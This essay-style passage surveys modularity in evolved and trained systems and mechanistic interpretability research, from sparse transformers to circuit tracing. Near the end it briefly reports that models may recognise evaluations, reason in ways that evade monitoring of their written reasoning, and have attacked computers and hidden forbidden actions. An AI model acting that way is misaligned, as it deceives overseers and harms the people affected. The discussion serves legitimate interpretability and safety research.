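Engineers often get the same benefit from links that are narrow instead of weak. Each column of the 6502's adder receives a single carry from its neighbour. A wrong carry can change the sum by 16, so the link isn't weak, but one digit is enough to describe everything that passes through it.

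The architecture of an ordinary language model permits modules but does little to encourage them. Each MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B can read all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream and add to all of them. Modules could still form if training set most of the weights on these connections close to zero.

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems make up a tiny share of all conceivable systems, yet are common in nature. He also saw that this observation might be biased, because complex systems without a hierarchy may largely escape our understanding. If so, the systems that scientists understand would look modular even if most others were not.

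### Changing goals and costly connections

Biologists find modules at many scales. Leland Hartwell and colleagues argued in 1999 that many of a cell's functions come from groups of interacting molecules and can't be assigned to single genes or proteins. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) gives examples from proteins to ecosystems, including proteins made of almost independent sections that evolution can swap.

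These modules don't always correspond to a list of parts. *Evolutionary tinkering vs. rational engineering in the times of synthetic biology* (de Lorenzo, 2018) reports an estimate that a living cell needs about 300 to 500 functions. But researchers who compared microbial genomes found no specific genes that all of them shared. Different microbes perform the same functions with different genes, so a biologist who compared only genes could miss the functions that the cells share.

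Evolved modules are harder to explain. Natural selection can't favor modularity now because it might help organisms adapt to new conditions later. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules arise when goals keep changing but share the same sub-problems. For example, a circuit might first have to detect whether exactly one of A and B is on *and* exactly one of C and D is on. The next goal replaces "and" with "or". A circuit that handles the two pairs separately has to change only the part that combines the results.

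In simulations, goals that changed this way produced modular networks, while a constant goal produced tangled ones that were slower to adapt. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later found the same effect in a model simple enough to solve with equations. But changing goals don't always produce modularity. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts that had to keep changing to escape parasites. Their gene networks did not become more modular at any setting, even when only half of the genes affected the contest with parasites.

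#### Charging for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a pressure that also applies when the goal stays the same. Connections in a nervous system take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Clune and colleagues evolved small networks that took input from a simulated retina of eight pixels. Each network had to decide whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and the right half. In 50 trials, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible pictures the network judged correctly. In another 50, selection also favoured shorter connections, but only a quarter of the time.

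They measured modularity with a quantity called $Q$, which compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For connections without a direction, it is

$$Q = \sum_s \left[\frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2\right]$$

where $L$ is the total number of connections, $l_s$ is the number inside module $s$, and $d_s$ is the number of connection ends attached to that module. A program looks for the division into modules that makes $Q$ largest. Two triangles joined by one line have seven connections. Each triangle contains three of them and has seven ends, so $Q = 2\,(3/7 - 1/4) \approx 0.36$.

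After 25,000 generations, the typical results were:

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Pictures judged correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt when "both sides" became "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt when "either side" became "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

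The two rows on adaptation come from further trials, in which every network had first reached a perfect score.

To find out why selection for performance alone didn't produce modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at every combination of modularity and connection cost. Networks with perfect performance existed throughout the range, including many with low modularity and high connection costs, so selection for performance didn't favor modular ones. However, the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were all highly modular.

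A connection cost can also produce modules that don't correspond to separate jobs. Clune and colleagues gave some networks a task that requires all eight pixels at once and can't be split into left and right halves. The connection cost still raised $Q$, though by less than on the divisible task. So clusters in a wiring diagram are a good place to look for functions, but they don't prove that the functions are separate.

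Connection costs affect larger-scale organisation too. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) found that networks did not become hierarchical without connection costs, even when the task was hierarchical. The pressures towards modularity also reinforce each other. Clune and colleagues got their most modular networks by combining connection costs with changing goals. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, gene networks first evolved to produce one pattern of activity and then two. Adding the second pattern made them more modular, especially when they had few connections.

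### Circuits that ignored the engineer's rules

Evolution can also produce circuits that an engineer can hardly separate into parts. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used simulated evolution to configure a physical FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible. The circuit had 100 cells available, each able to act as a logic gate, but no clock. Each cell responds within about 5 billionths of a second, while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a thousandth of a second, 200,000 times as long.

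A program started with 50 random configurations of 1,800 bits each, tested each one on the chip, and bred the next generation mainly from the best, making random changes. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells that mattered, first by tracing every wired path to the output. About half of the cells were on none of these paths. Next, a program fixed cells at constant values, one after another, and kept each change only if the circuit worked as well as before. This left 32 cells that could not be fixed without making the circuit worse, including a few with no wired path to the output. Fixing one of these few made the circuit much worse, even though no other cell used its output. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic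 fields.

As often happens with lesions, fixing any one of several cells in a corner did too little harm for the search program to detect, but fixing them all had a noticeable effect. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for minutes at a time.

Digital engineers rely on two simplifications that failed for Thompson's circuit. The first is that every signal is a 0 or a 1. A logic gate is really a group of transistors that amplifies voltages, but engineers can ignore this because they avoid arrangements in which the intermediate voltages matter. Thompson's program had no such rule, and during evolution the output often showed waveforms that would make no sense in a digital design. The second simplification is that parts affect each other only through wires. An analyst could recover a perfect netlist of the circuit, prove theorems about its logic, and still be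 wrong about what it does. Neuropeptides cause a similar problem for anyone who relies on the worm's wiring diagram.

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* describes a radio that Bird and Layzell evolved by accident. It broke a third assumption, about where the system ends. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular wave. As Schultz recounts, they banned capacitors, which engineers would normally use to set the frequency, and expected the circuits to use loops of amplifiers or gates instead. Half of the runs came within 1% of the target frequency, but the circuits contained none of the expected loops. Simulations of them did not oscillate, and the real circuits stopped working when somebody unplugged a nearby soldering iron.

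The wave came from a nearby computer. A long metal track on the circuit board served as the aerial, and the oscilloscope that measured the output provided the electrical ground. Studying the components on the board could not have explained the wave, because its source was elsewhere in the room. Even the circuits that did what Bird and Layzell intended were hard to explain, according to Salon's *When machines breed* (2004).

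Both experiments scored circuits only on their output and tested them on real hardware, where side effects could help. If Bird and Layzell had scored their circuits in simulation, the radio would have failed at once. Thompson was not surprised by the lack of modules, because the way the program encoded its circuits did nothing to favour them.

### Training networks with few connections

Ordinary training is closer to Clune and colleagues' trials without a connection cost. Engineers often add a small penalty for large weights, but this does little to eliminate connections entirely. In an earlier study that Clune and colleagues cite, making a learning algorithm keep connections short produced more modular networks, but other researchers couldn't reproduce this with different algorithms.

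Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a stricter rule in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each table to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream.

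The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, holding everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only these circuits severely damaged performance.

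One circuit uses only nine connections to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early neuron is active at any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to leave out the second bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. These results are strong evidence for the explanation because they confirmed a new prediction that could have failed.

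#### What sparsity costs

If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues could make up for this by enlarging the model without adding nonzero weights, which improved both its predictions and its circuits. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026. The largest language models have over a trillion weights.

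One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model to match the computations of an ordinary model that was already trained, along with a translator between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. They tried this on only two tasks, and it worked less well on the second.

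#### Are the circuits really there?

The circuit sizes depend on the search that finds the circuits. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work on three tasks in English. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of them, but the advantage was small and inconsistent on the third. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time. The model had no reason to learn this task, so the search can assemble a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising.

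Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked another language model for a short rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. They accepted a rule if this reliably undid at least three-quarters of the damage on new text and restoring the weight everywhere else undid little of it.

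By this test, they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model. In the fairest comparison, between another sparse model and an ordinary one with the same layout and training text, they could explain 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short description.

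#### Limiting activity instead of weights

Limiting how many neurons are active at once takes less compute. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons in each layer, of which only the eight most active could pass on a signal for each token. Another language model wrote descriptions of the neurons and used them to predict which texts would activate each one. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for an ordinary model that predicted stories equally well. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the ordinary one.

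For individual predictions, a typical circuit of 12 neurons could reproduce the model's answer almost fully. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a smaller, ordinary layer to imitate a sparse one, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. Superposition predicts this mixing when a network has too few neurons, but the experiment forced the compression, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

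Limiting how many neurons are active makes neurons easier to describe but does less to separate them, because each active neuron can still write to the whole residual stream. Leo Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that limiting the number of nonzero weights instead guarantees few interactions and leaves no interference weights.

### Which pressures predict separable parts

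| System | Origin | Pressure against extra connections | Separable parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOS 6502 | Design | Wires take up space on the chip | Yes |
| Fly's compass | Evolution | Wiring takes material and energy | Largely |
| Retina networks with a connection cost | Simulated evolution | Selection for short connections | In about half of trials |
| Retina networks without one | Simulated evolution | None | No |
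| Thompson's tone circuit | Simulated evolution | None, and side effects could help | No |
| Ordinary language model | Training | Very little | Some, with unclear boundaries |
| Weight-sparse language model | Training | Strict limit on their number | More, on simple tasks |

The retina networks are the best evidence that modules don't depend on a system's origin. Both groups evolved by the same process on the same task, and differed only in whether selection penalised connections. Design probably produces modules so reliably because engineers work under several of these pressures at once. They save space, and they reuse an adder in one product after another, which resembles Kashtan and Alon's changing goals. They also forbid the side effects that Thompson's circuit used. After reading a draft of Clune and colleagues' paper, another group found that penalising connections also made program-optimised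 computer-chip architectures more modular.

The evidence from trained networks shows that limiting connections makes circuits smaller, but not that it separates them. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The circuit is easy to read, but removing it might still disturb other behaviour. A limit that also favoured connections within groups might separate circuits better, as selection for short connections did in the retina networks.

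An animal also saves material and energy by growing fewer connections, but setting scattered weights to zero in a language model saves very little, because the hardware is built to multiply whole tables of weights. Gao and colleagues doubt that networks with scattered zeros will ever be as efficient as ordinary ones. If they are right, developers would have to pay extra for sparse wiring.

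## Why small networks yield more fully than language models

Researchers have worked out almost completely how a few small networks with ordinary, dense wiring do arithmetic, so sparse wiring is not the only thing that makes a trained network easy to explain. But they have only partial accounts of how language models produce even single answers. The difference isn't due to access, because researchers can read every weight and activation in both.

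### A network that adds on a circle

The best-known success is a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. For example, 50 + 80 is 130, which becomes 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network, which has one layer, 512 MLP neurons and roughly 227,000 weights. It receives two numbers and an equals sign, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. It starts with no information about the order of the numbers, so at first 50 is no closer to 51 than to 3. Training used 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

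The trained network arranges the numbers around a circle and adds by rotating. It represents a number $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, the coordinates of a point on the circle, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The whole number $k$ is the frequency, which sets how many times the sequence of numbers winds round the circle before it returns to its starting point. The attention and MLP parts multiply coordinates together to get the point for the sum:

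$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Sums above 112 need no special step, because 130 and 17 are the same point on the circle. The last set of weights then compares this point with the point for each possible answer $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The result is 1 if $c$ is the right answer and less for any other. A single frequency separates the answers poorly, though. With $k = 14$, the answer eight places away from the right one still gets 0.998. The network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their waves:

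$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. If every strength were 1, the right answer would score 5 and the answer eight places away would score 1.4, because the five waves peak together only at the right answer.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways. The formula, with only five strengths to adjust, accounted for 95% of the variation in all 1.4 million scores (113 for each question). Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with these approximations raised the loss by only 3%. The embeddings also contain a sixth frequency that the later parts of the network barely use, so examining the embeddings alone would have been slightly misleading.

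The lesions are the most convincing evidence, because each one tests a clear prediction of the account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, and removing all five from the MLP's output made the network do worse than random guessing. Removing everything except the five from the scores cut the loss by 70%, so whatever the formula leaves out is mostly noise that makes the network perform worse.

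The account also explained a delayed jump in accuracy during training, which researchers call grokking. The network soon answered all its training questions correctly but got most others wrong. Only after about 10,000 passes through the training questions did its accuracy on the others rise suddenly to nearly 100%. By tracking the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues found that the network itself changed gradually. It memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes, then developed the circular method over the next 8,000, although its accuracy on new questions hardly improved in that time. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circular method.

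Training removed the memorised answers because weight decay steadily pushes a network towards smaller weights, and the circular method needs less total weight than memorisation does. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the network never switched from memorised answers to the circular method.

It helped the investigators a great deal that the network had one job and that they could test their account on every possible question. Weight decay had also removed a rival solution that would have been much harder to describe. The investigators already knew the mathematics, which consisted of school trigonometry and the standard technique of breaking a pattern into waves. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) did not always have this last advantage, because it studied other modular operations, some of which have no known algorithm.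 It found exact analysis difficult and relied on indirect measures, such as how far a few frequencies dominate the weights.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for addition modulo 113, but pointed out that this use of waves is specific to that task. Researchers are still working out why training finds the solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers a theory for an even simpler network without attention. It compares the process to a lottery, in which the random starting weights give some frequencies a better chance than others.

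### Clocks and pizzas

A complete explanation of one network may not fit another network trained on the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small network to add modulo 59. One, a standard transformer, used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock. The other was the same except that its attention was constant, so it always combined the two numbers in the same way. This second network also placed the numbers on circles, but used them differently to compute the sum.

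An ordinary clock face shows how the two methods differ. To add 8 and 6, the clock method adds their angles, 240 and 180 degrees. The total of 420 degrees is the same position as 60 degrees, so the answer is 2. The pizza method takes the point halfway between 8 and 6, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same answer have their halfway points on one line through the centre. For the answer 2, this line contains the halfway points of 8 and 6, of 12 and 2, and of 1 and 1. The network only has to find the line closest to the halfway point, which is like finding the slice of pizza that contains that point.

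The pizza method suits a network with constant attention because it never has to multiply the two inputs. It needs only averages and absolute values, and two neurons that turn negative sums into zero can produce an absolute value between them:

$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

The method's weakness is numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. This weakness appears in the formula for the pizza's scores as an extra factor:

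$$\text{clock:}\;\; \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza:}\;\; \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the factor is only 0.027 for the most nearly opposite pairs. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the constant-attention network got 32.8% of the questions right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

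The extra factor also helps distinguish the two methods. The score of the right answer shouldn't depend on how far apart the two numbers are in a clock network, but it clearly did in the constant-attention network. On single circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%. An investigator who knew only the clock method could easily have taken the 75% as rough confirmation that the network used it.

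When Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and the strength of its attention, networks switched sharply between the two methods. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves. The number of frequencies also varies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while transformers used far fewer.

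Knowing the task and the mathematics therefore doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned. Zhong and colleagues could identify the algorithm because both candidates had exact formulas that made different predictions. Researchers studying language models rarely have even one such formula.

### A network almost as small, trained on text

Size alone doesn't explain the success with addition. Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that predicts ordinary text and has 2.9 million weights, about 13 times as many as the addition network. The text model can, for example, finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN".

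The score for each possible next token is the sum of contributions from the current token directly, from attention, and from the MLP. The direct route gives its highest score to "Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION", but "E" wins because all three score it fairly high. The addition network also combines contributions that are ambiguous on their own, but a single formula gives the amount each wave adds to each answer's score, and no comparable formula exists for the endings of English words.

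Turner and colleagues rewrote the model's 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. The strongest connections were often misleading. For example, the strongest direct connection from "IN" to an output leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection is an interference weight, a by-product of the crowded residual stream, and can only make the predictions worse.

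Measuring how much each connection affects the output helps remove such noise. Turner and colleagues deleted the 70% of connections with the least effect, and the model barely got worse. Deleting 85% did noticeably more harm and would still leave about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of weights in the original model. They suspect that better units would allow a shorter description than that. But even a one-layer network is hard to explain when it is trained to predict text.

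### One circuit in GPT-2

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues made an early attempt to explain a behaviour of a larger language model by studying how GPT-2 Small finishes the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary. They identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them by what they do. Some detect that the name "John" has appeared twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the attention of a third group, the name movers, away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name, Mary.

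Barez and colleagues list the study of this circuit among those that extended circuit research from image networks to language models. The account explains more than a list of important heads would, because it gives the order of the steps and what passes between them. But it is much less complete than the account of addition. It describes where information goes but not how the heads recognise a name, and it covers little of what the MLP neurons do. It also applies only to sentences built from templates. Wang and colleagues' own tests found gaps in it, and later lesion experiments showed how much work the backup heads could take over.

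Whole attention heads are also large units. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out that such components play many unrelated roles in different texts. A head that copies names in one sentence may do something else in the next, so the researchers looked for smaller units.

### Tracing answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's MLP neurons, the part they found hardest to interpret, with the features of a transcoder they trained. The result, called a replacement model, should be easier to follow. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates what the MLP blocks compute instead of reconstructing their activity. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language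 model, had 30 million features.

The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a smaller, 18-layer model, using text in which the original predicted the next token correctly but without great confidence. The best replacement chose the same token as the original half the time.

To study a particular prompt, they therefore added the transcoder's exact error at each point to the replacement and fixed its attention to match the original's. The corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match whether or not the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers changed features in the original model and checked how later features and the output changed. These changes generally matched expectations, with some deviations.

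Once attention is fixed, every feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the researchers can draw a graph of these contributions. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes the least important parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes (features and others) and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people must group similar features and work out what each group does.

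In one example, the 18-layer model was given the name of a made-up organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and it correctly added "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each led to features for writing that word's first letter in the right position, and these led to features for "DAG". "National" had hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model directs its attention, which their method takes as given.

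A companion study applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, and one of its clearest results concerned addition. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features estimates the size of the answer, while another uses the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Together they give 95. Although the model is large, the researchers had some of the same advantages on this task as Nanda and colleagues. Finding the last digit is addition modulo 10, and there are only 10,000 addition problems with numbers below 100, so they could plot a feature's activity on all of them.

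Such advantages were unusual. The Anthropic researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the share could be lower for arbitrary text. They also reported that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human work to analyze. Even then, a graph captured only a fraction of what the model computed. Each graph also explains only one answer, whereas the addition formula covers all 12,769 questions.

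#### What fixed attention left out

A later study of the same model showed how much can depend on attention. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave 129 two-choice questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered them all correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

In this preliminary work, Goel and colleagues traced many of the wrong answers to an interaction inside the attention heads. Features that detect harm combine with a refusal feature, and together they reduce the heads' attention to the correct answer. Weakening the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The March 2025 graphs could have shown what information the heads passed on, but not why they attended less to the correct answer. Goel and colleagues could find the reason partly because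 they had chosen a behaviour with an easily measured outcome and a matching set of harmless questions.

### Rules, facts and remainders

Several of the checks on the addition network become impossible when the task changes from addition to text. Nobody can test an account of a language model on every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens. Any test covers a negligible share of these, and some of the rest may use parts of the model in ways the test didn't reveal.

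Investigators can't expect a language model to improve when they remove everything outside one circuit, because the model performs many tasks, and parts that don't matter for completing an acronym may be essential for translating a sentence. They can still remove those parts and test the model only on acronyms, but they then have to repeat the work for every other task, including tasks nobody has thought of.

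Much of what a language model learns also follows no rule. Five frequencies can replace a table of 12,769 sums because every sum follows the same rule. But knowing that Lima is the capital of Peru doesn't help anyone work out the capital of Chile, so a model has to store the two facts separately. Researchers may find a short description of how the model looks up capitals, but a complete account of its answers would still have to include something like a list of countries and their capitals.

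The addition network had the same problem early in training, when it was memorising answers to about 3,800 questions. Nanda and colleagues expected the memorised solution to be spread over many frequencies, and used this to tell it apart from the circular method. The network became easy to explain only because a rule could replace the memorised answers, which weight decay then removed. Weight decay can't remove a memorised list of capitals without the model losing the facts.

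Explanations of language models also leave out much that is useful to the model, whereas the part left unexplained in the addition network was mostly noise. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs contain error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. These nodes have no incoming connections, so the graphs can't show what produced them.

The usual measurements can also understate how much of a model remains unexplained. Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are half a unit. An autoencoder might capture only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. This is plausible if many of the missing features are for rare facts that each affect very few tokens.

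### Handing the work to AI agents

Some of the difficulty is just the amount of work, and AI systems now do part of it. AI agents described the neurons in Tigges and colleagues' study, and a language model proposed the rules for individual weights in Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's study.

These projects have produced tested descriptions of many more parts. They have done less to show how the parts work together, which took most of the human effort in tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents should help most where a quick test can reject a wrong explanation. For modular addition, a program can compare any proposed formula with every score the network gives. For a circuit in a language model, an agent could run many more lesions than a person could, but it would be just as uncertain whether the explanation held on untested prompts. Barez and colleagues propose guardrails for automated interpretability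 and want to combine it with human analysis.

### Is a full explanation still the goal?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that researchers could come to understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. The goal, something like a very precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, had long seemed distant, but recent breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track.

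Other researchers were becoming less hopeful. Neel Nanda, who had done most of the work on the addition network, now led a team at Google DeepMind. In December 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring its progress on them. The team was disappointed by how little ambitious reverse-engineering had achieved, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered most, such as large models acting as agents in complex environments and reasoning at length.

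In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda named Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an important influence. A model with evaluation awareness can recognise that it is being tested, so its good behaviour in a test can be misleading. Investigators can study this ability without explaining the rest of the model.

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described its move away from full decomposition. Lindsey gives several reasons, one of which is that reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers need tools that inspect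 activations directly.

Developers also need to investigate incidents. Claude and other systems have attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and finding the cause often depends on knowing what was happening inside the model when it acted. Anthropic also wants to catch bad behaviour during training and predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour. These reasons are mostly about what developers need soon and don't show that a full explanation is impossible. Google DeepMind's disappointment, however, is at least some evidence that a full explanation is very hard.

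The Jacobian lens, one of Anthropic's newer tools, estimates how small changes in a layer's activity would affect the model's output, averages the estimates over many positions in a text, and uses the result to translate the activity into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by sorting the activity into clusters and largely discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. The new version revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Such a tool could show a developer a concept that the model never mentions, but not how the model arrived at that concept or what it would do with it.

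#### The case for continuing

The main argument for continuing is that a tool built for a known problem may miss an unknown one. testingthewaters recalls that the field's original motivation included predicting harmful behaviour before anyone had seen it, even in models that didn't exist yet. Developers know to monitor for deception, but a complete description of a model could, in principle, reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to look for.

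Cammarata makes the most optimistic case. He thinks most neurons are already readable, so he wants researchers to study neurons and circuits directly and have agents run experiments on a large scale. He says his retrained version of InceptionV1 is the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and that his team has found similarly readable neurons in language models with trillions of weights.

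Readable neurons would remove one obstacle, but the stored facts and the inputs that nobody can enumerate would remain. Nanda and colleagues could also claim more than "mostly understand", because the network improved when they removed what their formula left out. A similar result for even a very small model trained on text would do a lot to revive the original goal, but Turner and colleagues are still far from one with their one-layer model.

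## Explanations that fit and are still wrong

Interpretability papers mostly describe analyses that worked, and a misleading result can look like a success, as the 6502's neat tuning curves for brightness did. To test a method, researchers need a case where a sound method should find nothing or something different.

### Randomised networks

Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most for a network's answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested them by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones and drawing the maps again. With some popular methods, the maps barely changed. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so a map that looks the same for both networks can't explain how the trained one does it. These maps had looked convincing because they mostly traced the edges in the picture.

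Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and trained autoencoders on five versions of the models:

| Version | What remains of the training |
|---|---|
| Trained | Everything |
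| Random weights, trained embeddings | The embeddings, and the mean and spread of each table of weights |
| Random weights and embeddings | Only the mean and spread of each table |
| Untrained | Nothing |
| Noise control | All the weights, but every token gets a new random embedding each time it appears |

Researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model read the passages on which a feature was most active and wrote a description of it. It was then given passages with some words marked, and used the description to judge which marks were in the right places. For the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while those for the noise control stayed near chance.

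The randomised models did well because they still turn the same token into similar activity wherever it appears. One feature from a randomised model responded to the word "small" and another to "tasks", and both are easy to describe. The noise control breaks the link between a token and its activity, so there is no pattern to describe.

Random weights can also preserve more complicated structure in the text. Suppose the activity entering a layer is $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists the strengths of a few active features and $D$ contains their directions. Multiplying by any table of weights $W$ gives

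$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which contains the same features in new directions. An autoencoder may therefore recover features of the text that the network has merely passed on.

The result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing real in trained models. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

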